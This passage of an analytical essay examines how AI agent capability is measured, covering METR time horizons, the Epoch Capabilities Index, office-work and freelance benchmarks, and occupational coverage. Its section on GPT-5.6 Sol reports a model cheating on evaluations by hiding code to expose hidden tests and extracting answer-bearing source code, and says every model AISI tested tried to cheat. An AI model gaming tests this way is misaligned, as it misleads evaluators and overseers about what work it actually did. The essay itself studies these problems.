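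Differences between fields are much larger. Kwa reports that a follow-up found similar horizons in mathematics and software. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. An agent with a ten-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 6 to 15 minutes on these tasks. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world at about two minutes. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Any single figure for AI in general would therefore depend almost entirely on the mix of tasks used to calculate it.

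In some fields, a time horizon barely exists. METR found only a weak relation between human time and success in video understanding, and Nguyen and Fithian cite work by Mertens and colleagues (2026) that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly track the hours it takes, and a model's success, and Kwa still doesn't know why. Agents on such tasks resemble the even agent, and a curve through their results would cross 50% at a nearly arbitrary length, if it crossed at all.

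Within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work. They need much less context than the average task in the middle of a larger project (Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time, so an eight-hour horizon represents much less than a day's work for an experienced employee.

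Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether models will soon replace knowledge workers. He points to differences from real work that METR itself lists: a program scores every task, no task involves other agents, few require using a scarce resource sparingly, and few penalize mistakes. He also objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. The listed differences show that a software horizon doesn't transfer directly to a job, but they don't make comparisons between models meaningless, since all models face the same tasks and the same human times. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from companies' internal data that such horizons greatly overstate what agents manage in real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates 46% success on two-to-four-hour research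 tasks in October 2026.

### The precision of a published horizon

METR estimates its margin of error by drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data, with repeats allowed, and refitting the curve each time. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee. The upper limit is so high because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR had too few tasks the model couldn't do to determine the task length at which it stops succeeding.

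Barry estimates how much each choice in the analysis matters for the 50% horizons of recent models.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower with other reasonable curves |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others |
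| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
| A mistake in the fitting procedure, which METR corrected in March 2026 | Up to 20% lower after the correction |

He considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Removing the 34 public tasks from METR's set lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, and nearly all of that drop comes from a handful of machine-learning research problems. On four of these, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% of its runs on one and in all of them on the other three. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also strong on other optimisation problems. Barry suspects that the jump is real and that it shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

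Shashwat Goel had made a similar criticism in December 2025. He counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours in METR's original set of about 170, though most of the leading horizons that year fell in that range. If an agent always passes seven of those 14 tasks and always fails the other seven, its success rate has a standard error of 13 percentage points, however often it repeats them. With a slope of 0.6, an error of that size near the 50% point changes the estimated horizon by a factor of nearly 1.9. The fit also uses shorter and longer tasks, but they help only to the extent that the assumed shape of the curve is right.

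The human times are another weak point. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. These errors do not simply cancel, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose length METR has overestimated, and the strongest models' horizons depend on those tasks. When Barry capped every task at eight hours, recent models' horizons fell by 10–15%.

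METR's method can also underestimate horizons, because it ignores human attempts that failed. A failure after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than six. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, took failed attempts into account and found horizons 28–47% higher. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

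The trend is more reliable than the level because the doubling time depends only on the ratios between models' horizons. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor too, and the ratios don't change. But the trend will also be wrong if the error grows with the length of the task, which is a real possibility. Kwa passes on a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a related bias that the public data can't rule out.

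### Equal multiples and equal steps

METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's formula also implies that the two rises are equally large, because it assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same difficulty for an agent.

Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's public data. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that simultaneously estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers. A task counts as difficult if models that do well on other tasks fail it, so its difficulty need not follow from its length. They then fitted a spline, a flexible curve that they constrained never to fall, to the relation between human time and difficulty.

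The curve is close to METR's straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than two-minute tasks, so a small gain in ability was enough to raise a model's horizon from about 2 minutes to about 30. The step from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

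The flat stretch could reflect software work in general or just this set of tasks. Tasks differ in topic and messiness as well as length, and Barry notes that the types that happen to be common at a given length have a lot of influence on the results. With 228 tasks, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

The correction is substantial for the models it affects, which had METR horizons between 2 and 15 minutes and date mostly from the period of GPT-4. Some of the new estimates lie outside METR's 95% intervals. To check whether the flexible curve was only fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian held out a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the results on them. Their predictions were better than those from METR's type of curve on all twelve measures they tried. Most of the gain came from the models in the flat stretch, and few of the differences would be convincing for one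 model alone. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the correction changes the chart's earlier points more than its latest ones.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and one of their results is rather favourable to METR. They estimated each model's ability without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, then rescaled the estimates and compared them with METR's published horizons. The two were almost identical (R² = 0.996), and METR's horizons were closer to these estimates than to the corrected horizons. METR's chart may thus be a good record of ability on these tasks, with an axis in minutes that is inaccurate in places.

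Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same difference in temperature. Without such a scale, we can't claim that AI improves exponentially, or that one model was a bigger leap than another. If he is right, a doubling of the horizon is still a fact about task length, but we can't conclude from it how much more capable the agent has become.

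### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol

The time horizon calculation assumes that a model that passes a task has actually done it. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the model often exploited the test. For example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* reports that the horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, about 71 hours if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

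A hypothetical example shows how scoring can have such a large effect. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks of about 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in four, fails honestly in three, and cheats its way to a pass in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (four out of seven) if those attempts are excluded, and 70% if they count as successes. With a slope of 0.6, curves through these three points cross 50% at about 10, 22 and 43 hours. With a slope of 0.4, they cross at about 8, 26 and 70 hours, so the three disputed attempts make a ninefold difference. The difference is larger with the lower slope because a shallower curve turns the same change in success rate into a larger change in length.

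The 270-hour figure is also nine times the length of the longest task in the set. When a model passes most of the long tasks, the point where its success rate would fall to 50% depends only on the assumed shape of the curve.

None of the three ways to score cheating attempts is clearly right. Counting them as failures can understate an agent's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly if the loophole had been closed. Leaving them out assumes that the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, and agents may well cheat most when they are stuck. Counting them as successes credits the agent with work it didn't do. For an employer who wants the work done, the lowest figure, which counts cheating as failure, is probably the most relevant, since a program that passes its tests by reading the answers is useless to her. METR considered none of the three figures robust.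 The problem isn't limited to OpenAI. In July, AISI reported that every model it had tested for this behaviour had tried to cheat.

### Longer tasks and tasks of judgement

By the middle of 2026, the task set could no longer reliably measure the strongest models. Claude Mythos Preview, added on 8 May, was the last model on METR's old chart. Marcus gives its horizon as up to 16 hours. From that day, METR marked everything above 16 hours as unreliable. Several other models released that spring, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had no published horizon. The old task set therefore gave METR usable but wide estimates for models up to about the beginning of 2026, and at best a rough lower limit for the leading models after that.

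METR responded on 20 November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research. The evaluations add tasks that take people far longer than those in the old set, as well as more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in *MIT Technology Review*.

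The old chart needed longer tasks, because a horizon is well determined only if the set includes tasks that the agent fails. But longer tasks make the other problems worse. Four human attempts at a 100-hour task take 400 hours of skilled work, so timings will be scarce and METR will be tempted to rely on estimates. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that beyond the old limit of about 30 hours, difficulty could rise unusually slowly or quickly with length, and that the usual checks on METR's formula would not detect this. An increase in the horizon from 30 to 100 hours could therefore reflect a small improvement in ability or a very large one.

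Kwa notes that such figures are also hard to interpret because people rarely spend months on a self-contained task without talking to anyone. A three-year horizon could mean that an agent matches a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone. METR's old tasks don't distinguish between the two because they included no exchanges with a human.

The November evaluations also covered work that depends on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who worked on the Princeton study of reliability, welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

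These results fit the explanation that training on checkable rewards has pushed coding and mathematics ahead of other work. They are also much harder to chart. METR's researchers had to judge the evaluation designs themselves, so the result depends on their standards as well as on the models. When no design is useful, the success rate is zero, which can't be converted into a time horizon and doesn't show how close the models are to producing a useful design. A later model could be much better at designing evaluations and still score zero.

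## Capability indices built from incomplete results

METR can put models on one chart because it runs them all on the same tasks. Most published results are less consistent, because developers and independent testers run each new model on whichever benchmarks are current. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the leading models all score too close to 100% for the test to distinguish them. Testers then move on to harder benchmarks, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no test in common.

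A capability index estimates one score per model from these overlapping results. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. Google DeepMind funded the paper and two of the company's researchers co-wrote it, but Epoch AI publishes the index independently.

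### Joining benchmarks through shared models

The index gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Scores follow the same S-shaped curve that METR fits, with the difficulty of a whole benchmark in place of the length of a task. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML (slope 0.08) and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). A model must gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but about 13 on ARC-AGI.

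The fitting procedure looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together come closest to the observed scores, so nobody sets the difficulties by hand. This is a form of the item-response theory that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's individual tasks. The ECI uses the average score on each benchmark, because results for single questions often aren't available.

A small invented case shows how two models can be compared when they share only one benchmark.

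| | Old benchmark | Shared benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 73% | 27% | not run |
| Newer model | not run | 73% | 27% |

Suppose that all three slopes are 0.1 and the shared benchmark has a difficulty of 140. The older model's score of 27% on that benchmark means that α(C − D) is ln(0.27/0.73), or about −1, so its ability is 10 points below 140, at 130. The newer model's score of 73% puts its ability 10 points above 140, at 150. The older model's 73% on the old benchmark then gives that benchmark a difficulty of 120, and the newer model's 27% on the new benchmark gives that one a difficulty of 160. With these values, the formula predicts that the older model should score about 5% on the new benchmark and the newer model about 95% on the old one.

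The 20-point gap between the models comes entirely from the shared benchmark, since the other two scores only determine the estimated difficulty of the other two tests. If the shared benchmark's slope were 0.2, the gap would be 10 points. The four scores aren't enough to estimate the slope, because with unknown slopes there are six quantities to estimate. A real index depends on scores from many other models on the same tests.

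It also depends on scores that aren't too close to 0% or 100%. With a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.4 points of ability, and a rise from 98% to 99% to about 7 points, so a few faulty questions could affect the estimate more than a real improvement would. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. At the other end of the scale, hardly any model does well on new benchmarks yet, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

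The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It reports a 90% interval for every other model relative to these two. Because the procedure fits all the results jointly, a model's value can shift when someone publishes results for other models.

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Both rises add the same amount to the log-odds of the score on a given benchmark, but this follows from the curve chosen for the formula. An unevenly stretched scale, with the curve adjusted to match, would fit the same scores equally well, so Lewis's objection that capability measures lack equal steps applies to the ECI too.

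### One ability for every task

Because all its slopes are positive, the formula makes the strong assumption that the model with the higher ability should score higher on every benchmark, whatever it tests. If that model scores lower on one, the fit can only treat the result as noise. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe what a model can do, and used one to see whether the simplest version would work.

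The assumption fails when people and models are compared on the same scale. In the comparison described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than the human contestants on competition mathematics and much worse than the average person on visual puzzles. The formula cannot produce both results, whatever abilities it assigns to the model and to people. Epoch AI avoids this problem by comparing only language models with one another. Its difficulty scores therefore measure how hard a benchmark is for models, and a test that any child could pass may count as hard.

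Among agents, the assumption fails when profiles differ. Take the invented researcher's uneven agent, with its 80% on monitoring, 60% on analysis and 25% on infrastructure code, and add a mirror agent that scores 25%, 60% and 80%. Treat each kind of work as a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, and suppose that results from many other models have already settled those values. The least-squares fit then gives these abilities:

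| Benchmarks run | Uneven agent | Mirror agent |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 142 | 142 |
| Monitoring and analysis | 148 | 137 |
| Analysis and infrastructure code | 137 | 148 |

The two agents are the same in every row, but the gap between their indices ranges from zero to more than half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and either agent can be ahead. If each developer published only its agent's two best results, both agents would have an index of 148.

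Epoch AI tries to limit that kind of selection by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report results whether or not they are favourable to the developer. It still has to choose which benchmarks to include. Ho and colleagues suspect that their set leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without any change in the models.

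The weights in a plain weighted average are explicit, so anyone who disagrees with them can change them. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* builds an engineering index from 30% engineering knowledge, 20% science, 20% reasoning, 15% agentic coding and 15% agentic knowledge work. But such an average requires every model to have a result on every component, and the ECI was designed to avoid this requirement.

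The choice of benchmarks changes the scores of real models. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed at their general-index values and re-estimates each model's ability from its coding or mathematics benchmarks alone. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160, and worse elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Anthropic's Claude models score higher on the coding index than on the general one, and lower on the mathematics index. The mathematics gap may be closing, since it was within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

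These indices can't show whether models are improving faster at coding than at mathematics, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. A forecaster who wants to know which parts of an uneven profile are changing, and how fast, needs the separate scores.

### How many abilities the scores reveal

Benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together. When Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks ranked the same models, the median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Pairs from different fields agreed nearly as well as pairs from the same field.

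Much of this agreement could come from comparing old models with new ones. If two benchmarks each rank five old and five new models, and every new model beats every old one on both, the rank correlation across all ten is 0.76 even when the two rankings are unrelated within each group. Epoch AI gives the same warning, and notes that benchmarks may disagree more about models released close together. Someone choosing an agent usually has to compare such models, so the 0.73 probably overstates how well one benchmark can substitute for another.

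Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further dimensions with principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the sum that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component captured about half the variance, and all its weights were positive, which is consistent with a general ability. The second captured only slightly more variance than it would in random data of the same shape, and the rest captured no more than noise would.

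The second component has positive weights on office tasks, operating a computer through its screen and a factory-building game, and negative weights on video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, while GPT-5 scored lowest. This component matters more for measuring agents than its size suggests, because the benchmarks with positive weights require the model to act as an agent.

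The analysis covered only benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. It filled in the remaining missing scores from the five nearest neighbours in the data, which may have made the models look more alike than they are. With so few models, noise could also hide a real third or fourth dimension.

Two explanations of the first component fit these results. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, and a developer who raises it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, which rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for each. The Claude pattern is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding by agents and mathematical ability didn't automatically improve as well. Heavy spending on training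 data for particular industries also suggests a contingent world.

How far an index can be trusted outside its own benchmarks depends on whether its scores reflect one general ability or several that developers raise separately. If there is one ability, a high score is good evidence of how well a model will write a researcher's infrastructure code, even though no benchmark contains that code. Otherwise, the score is good evidence only about work that resembles what developers trained for. One test is to check whether scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for follow the general trend. This is hard for outsiders, who don't know what was in the training data and so can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

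### Predicting results that nobody has run

The practical argument for an index is that it predicts missing results. In Ho and colleagues' data, it explained on average 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, though it had been fitted to those same scores. METR's time horizons provided a harder test because they weren't among the 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models to fit a line relating ability to the logarithm of the horizon, then tested it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. These models also came from different years, so some of that success may again reflect the difference between old and new models.

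*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) went further and predicted agents' results from tests that involve no agent. It estimates that running an agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 coding tasks, costs $1.19 per task, or about $600 in total. Short questions about reasoning, planning or code cost between a fraction of a cent and a few cents each. The study had nearly 60,000 such questions from 19 benchmarks to draw on, along with results from 14 models on four agent benchmarks.

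For each agent benchmark, Song and colleagues select a small set of questions, about 100 in the main example. They favour questions that rank the models in the same order as the agent benchmark and that capture the main patterns in the whole pool. A regression then converts a model's answers into a predicted agent score. To test this, they left out one model at a time and predicted its score from the other 13. The predictions were off by less than four percentage points on average and identified the better of two models about 85% of the time. This cost less than 1% as much as running the full test.

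With 60,000 questions and 13 models, some questions will match almost any ranking by chance, so it's important that the model left out played no part in selecting them. There are 91 pairs among 14 models, so 85% accuracy still leaves about 14 pairs in the wrong order. Three of the four agent benchmarks also involve software engineering, so the method has passed a fair test, but only on a rather narrow set of work.

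PACE also supports a single index less strongly than it first appears to, because it chooses different questions and weights for each agent benchmark. It would work even if agents had many separate abilities, provided that the cheap questions covered them. It does support the claim that agent results follow a pattern. It can be calibrated only for tasks that a dozen or so agents have already attempted, which rules out most of the researcher's work.

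### Routine office work and company tasks

*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) reports that rankings on conventional benchmarks poorly predict how well agents do routine office work. Its Kamiwaza Agentic Merit Index (KAMI) tests agents on handling files, extracting facts from long texts, and answering business questions from spreadsheets and databases. The test program creates 30 versions of each of 19 question templates, with random values and files so that a model can't have memorised the answers, and usually runs the whole set eight times. Across 35 model configurations, newer members of the open-weight Llama and Qwen families didn't always beat older ones, even though they generally do on conventional benchmarks.

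This is a valid warning for a company that picks a model from a leaderboard, but it doesn't refute the ECI. Roig compared KAMI with conventional rankings, not with the ECI, and tested mostly small and medium-sized open models, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the only commercial one. These models are fairly close in ability, and rankings are least stable when models are close. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, which would inflate these models' scores. KAMI also has weaknesses, since its 170,000 graded items come from only 19 templates and Roig works for the company that created it.

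In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their main business. They tested complete products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each with several models. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100. Scores varied by occupational field, from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources.

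Lu and colleagues conclude that no single aggregate score captures whether an agent is ready for production. That is right as advice about what to delegate. But the spread between fields is weak evidence against a single ability, because the formula allows some benchmarks to be harder than others for every agent. Only a change in the agents' ranking from one field to the next would contradict the idea of a single ability.

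A more damaging result from AlphaEval is that the same Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.45 in Codex, 11 points lower than in Claude Code. The ECI gives each model one value, regardless of the software around it. When Ho and colleagues had several results for a model in different settings, they took the highest. That makes sense for measuring a model's best performance, but the researcher will use one particular product, and the model may perform worse in it.

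Lu and colleagues also convert scores into the dollar value of the professional labour an agent delivers, which can change the ranking again. Suppose an hour of the researcher's monitoring is worth $40, an hour of analysis $100 and an hour of infrastructure code $150. Her uneven agent and the even agent from the first section both succeed at 63% of her hours. Over 100 hours, the even agent delivers work worth $5,040 and the uneven agent only $4,150, because its failures are concentrated in the most expensive hours.

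### Keeping the profile

An evaluator can match the profile to the demands of a job instead of compressing it. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual benchmark score to knowing that a high jumper has cleared 85% of her attempts. Knowing that she clears two metres would be more useful, because anyone could then predict how she will do at a given height.

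The suitability score is based on 18 capabilities related to memory, control of attention and action, understanding of objects and space, and communication. For each capability, a written rubric defines six levels of demand, from 0 (the task doesn't need it) to 5 (the task needs a level that few people reach). A language model applies the rubrics to thousands of existing benchmark questions. An agent's level on a capability is roughly the demand at which it starts to fail. The score combines these levels with ratings from 410 employees in six occupational fields, who rated how important each capability is for their work. When a new model comes out, only the agent's levels need updating.

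Prunty and colleagues tested the first half of the method on synthetic agents whose capabilities they had set, and it recovered those capabilities. They then profiled six real AI systems. Neither step shows that an agent with a high suitability score does the job well, and they recommend using the scores to decide what to pilot, not to replace a pilot.

Importance ratings also don't measure the level of each capability that a duty requires. Suppose that a duty needs level 3 in both working memory and spatial understanding, with importance weights of 0.7 and 0.3. An agent with levels 5 and 1 has a weighted average of 3.8, and an agent with level 3 in both has 3.0. The first agent looks more suitable but fails, because its strong working memory can't make up for its weak spatial understanding. Rating actual tasks with the same rubrics would fix this, but few workplaces have suitable records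 of their tasks or the staff time to rate them.

The employees' ratings converged on a common core of capabilities across different activities, which may limit how much the profile adds. If jobs have nearly the same weights, each agent scores nearly the same for all of them, and the method ranks the agents in much the same order everywhere, as a single index would. Differences between jobs would then have to come from the capability levels each job demands, which the employees didn't rate.

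A measure of jaggedness summarizes the shape of a profile, where an index summarizes its height. Morris and colleagues first express each score as a distance from human performance:

z = (model's score − human average)/(human standard deviation)

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of a model's z values, each limited to between −3 and 3 so that one extreme result can't dominate. A model with the same z on every task has a J of 0. With two tasks, J is half the difference between the two z values. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human contestants in mathematics and 1.02 below the human average on the visual puzzles, which gives a J of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro was 2.29 above in mathematics and 0.47 above on the puzzles, which gives a J of 0.91.

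Some of the fall in J comes from the tests rather than from the model becoming more even. The highest possible score is 2.50 standard deviations above the human average on the mathematics competition, but only 1.57 on the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro had little room left to improve in mathematics, so the gap between its two scores was almost bound to shrink. A model with perfect scores on both tests would still have a J of about 0.47, even though neither test could detect a weakness in it.

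J also depends on which people took the tests. If ordinary adults had taken the mathematics competition instead of strong students, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on it would probably have reached the limit of 3, and its J would have been about 2.0. A useful version of J would need the average and spread of scores from a comparable human group on every task in the profile, and few benchmarks have such data. Morris and colleagues leave the measurement of real models to later work.

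## Success on benchmark tasks and success on actual work

Averages, horizons and indices describe only the tasks an agent was tested on, but an employer also cares about the rest of the job. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of a task set that represents 60% of a job. The tested part contributes 0.6 × 80%, or 48 percentage points, to the success rate on the whole job. The untested part contributes between 0 points, if the agent always fails at it, and 40 points, if it always succeeds. The success rate on the whole job could therefore be from 48% to 88%.

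With coverage c and a success rate s on the covered work, the limits are

cs ≤ success rate on the whole job ≤ cs + (1 − c)

The distance between the limits is 1 − c, whatever the score. More tasks of the same kinds, or more attempts at each, make s more precise but don't bring the limits closer together. To show that an agent succeeds at three quarters of a job, an evaluator needs a task set that covers at least three quarters of it, even if the agent scores perfectly.

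The task set that left out the invented researcher's infrastructure code covered 80% of her hours, and the uneven agent scored 72.5% on it. Its score across all her work must therefore be between 58% and 78%, and the true figure of 63% is near the bottom of that range. An evaluator could narrow the range by arguing that the agent does no better on the untested work than on the tested work, which would lower the upper limit to 72.5%. That is often reasonable, because evaluators tend to leave out untidy work. But some also reject tasks that agents already do well, as Cole and colleagues did for OWE-Bench, and then the untested work includes an easy part of the job.

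An agent's progress can be easier to estimate than its level of performance. Suppose its score on the same 60% of the job rises from 40% to 80% in a year. Its success rate on the whole job was between 24% and 64% before, and is between 48% and 88% after. These ranges overlap, so the agent could have become worse at the job overall, but only if its performance on the untested work fell sharply. If that performance stayed the same, the success rate on the whole job rose by 24 percentage points.

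### Reweighting to the real mix

A task set can also cover every kind of work but in the wrong proportions. Suppose that of an evaluator's 100 tasks for the researcher's job, 20 are on monitoring, 20 on analysis and 60 on infrastructure code. The uneven agent scores 43% on them. The evaluator can correct this the way pollsters correct a sample with too many pensioners. Multiplying the success rate on each kind of work by its share of the researcher's hours, then adding the results, gives 63% again.

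The correction makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because 20 monitoring tasks now have half the weight. With one attempt at each task, the standard error is 5.7 points, compared with 4.4 if the mix of 100 tasks had matched her hours.

Reweighting can't account for a kind of work that has no tested tasks. If the set contains no infrastructure code, there is no success rate to multiply by 20%. The usual workaround is to scale up the other weights until they add up to 100%, which gives 72.5%. This assumes that the agent succeeds at infrastructure code as often as it does, on average, at the other work.

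Reweighting also doesn't correct a poor selection of tasks within a category. If the only analyses in the set are routine plots, at which the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the reweighted figure is 72%, because the set leaves out contradictory results. The coverage limits fail here too, because coverage appears complete and the limits assume that the measured rate is right for the covered work.

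### Which occupations the benchmarks cover

Existing agent benchmarks have too few tasks in some occupations to be reweighted to match the American labour market. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the 1,016 occupations in O*NET. They used a language model to match about 10,000 of the tasks to the occupations and skills involved. People who checked 90 of the matches agreed with the model about nine times in ten.

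The benchmark tasks are overwhelmingly in computing and mathematics, a field that accounts for 7.6% of American employment. Other fields are underrepresented partly because they involve physical work, but several of them are mostly digital.

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
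| Legal work | 70% | 0.3% |

The last share is about 60 of 19,179 examples for all legal work. An evaluator could weight those examples by lawyers' share of the economy, but the result would depend almost entirely on a few dozen tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to benchmark builders' preference for fields where they can easily write instructions and check answers.

Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 13 of the study's 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of its 41 skills (85.4%), but a single task is enough for a job family or skill to count as covered. SWE-bench reaches three job families with 2,294 tasks, while OpenAI's GDPval reaches eleven with 220. The coverage percentages would be much lower if they were weighted by working time, since one task is weak evidence about the rest of a job family.

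### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks from 2025 were designed to resemble paid work more closely, and their first results differed widely. OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025 with tasks from 44 occupations (Tech Trenches, *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*). Professional judges compare a model's work with that of human experts (One Useful Thing, *The twilight of the chatbots*). Early models were near parity with the professionals on tasks such as writing, web search and administration.

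That summary of GDPval comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the other benchmark. This benchmark consists of 240 freelance projects, including architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. Experienced freelancers, most of them from the platform Upwork, sold the researchers work they had already done for clients. Each project includes the original brief, the input files and the professional's finished product. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

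The agent receives the brief and the files, and trained people compare its product with the professional's. The agent succeeds if its product fulfils the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a separate checklist for each project, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. The graders therefore judge the product as a whole.

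The best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects, or about six of them. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. The graders agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but when nearly everything fails, even unreliable graders would usually agree. Two graders who each accepted 2.5% of the products at random would agree about 95% of the time.

Both benchmarks compare an agent with a professional, so the gap between parity and 2.5% comes mainly from the difference in their tasks. GDPval consists of single tasks that an agent completes in one go, many of them the kind of writing and office work that language models do best. A Remote Labor Index project is a whole commission, and it may involve drawings, animation or sound, where one visible flaw can make the product unacceptable. If an animation has ten parts and the agent gets each right 80% of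 the time, independently, the whole is right only 11% of the time. An agent could therefore match professionals on parts of a job and still complete hardly any commissions.

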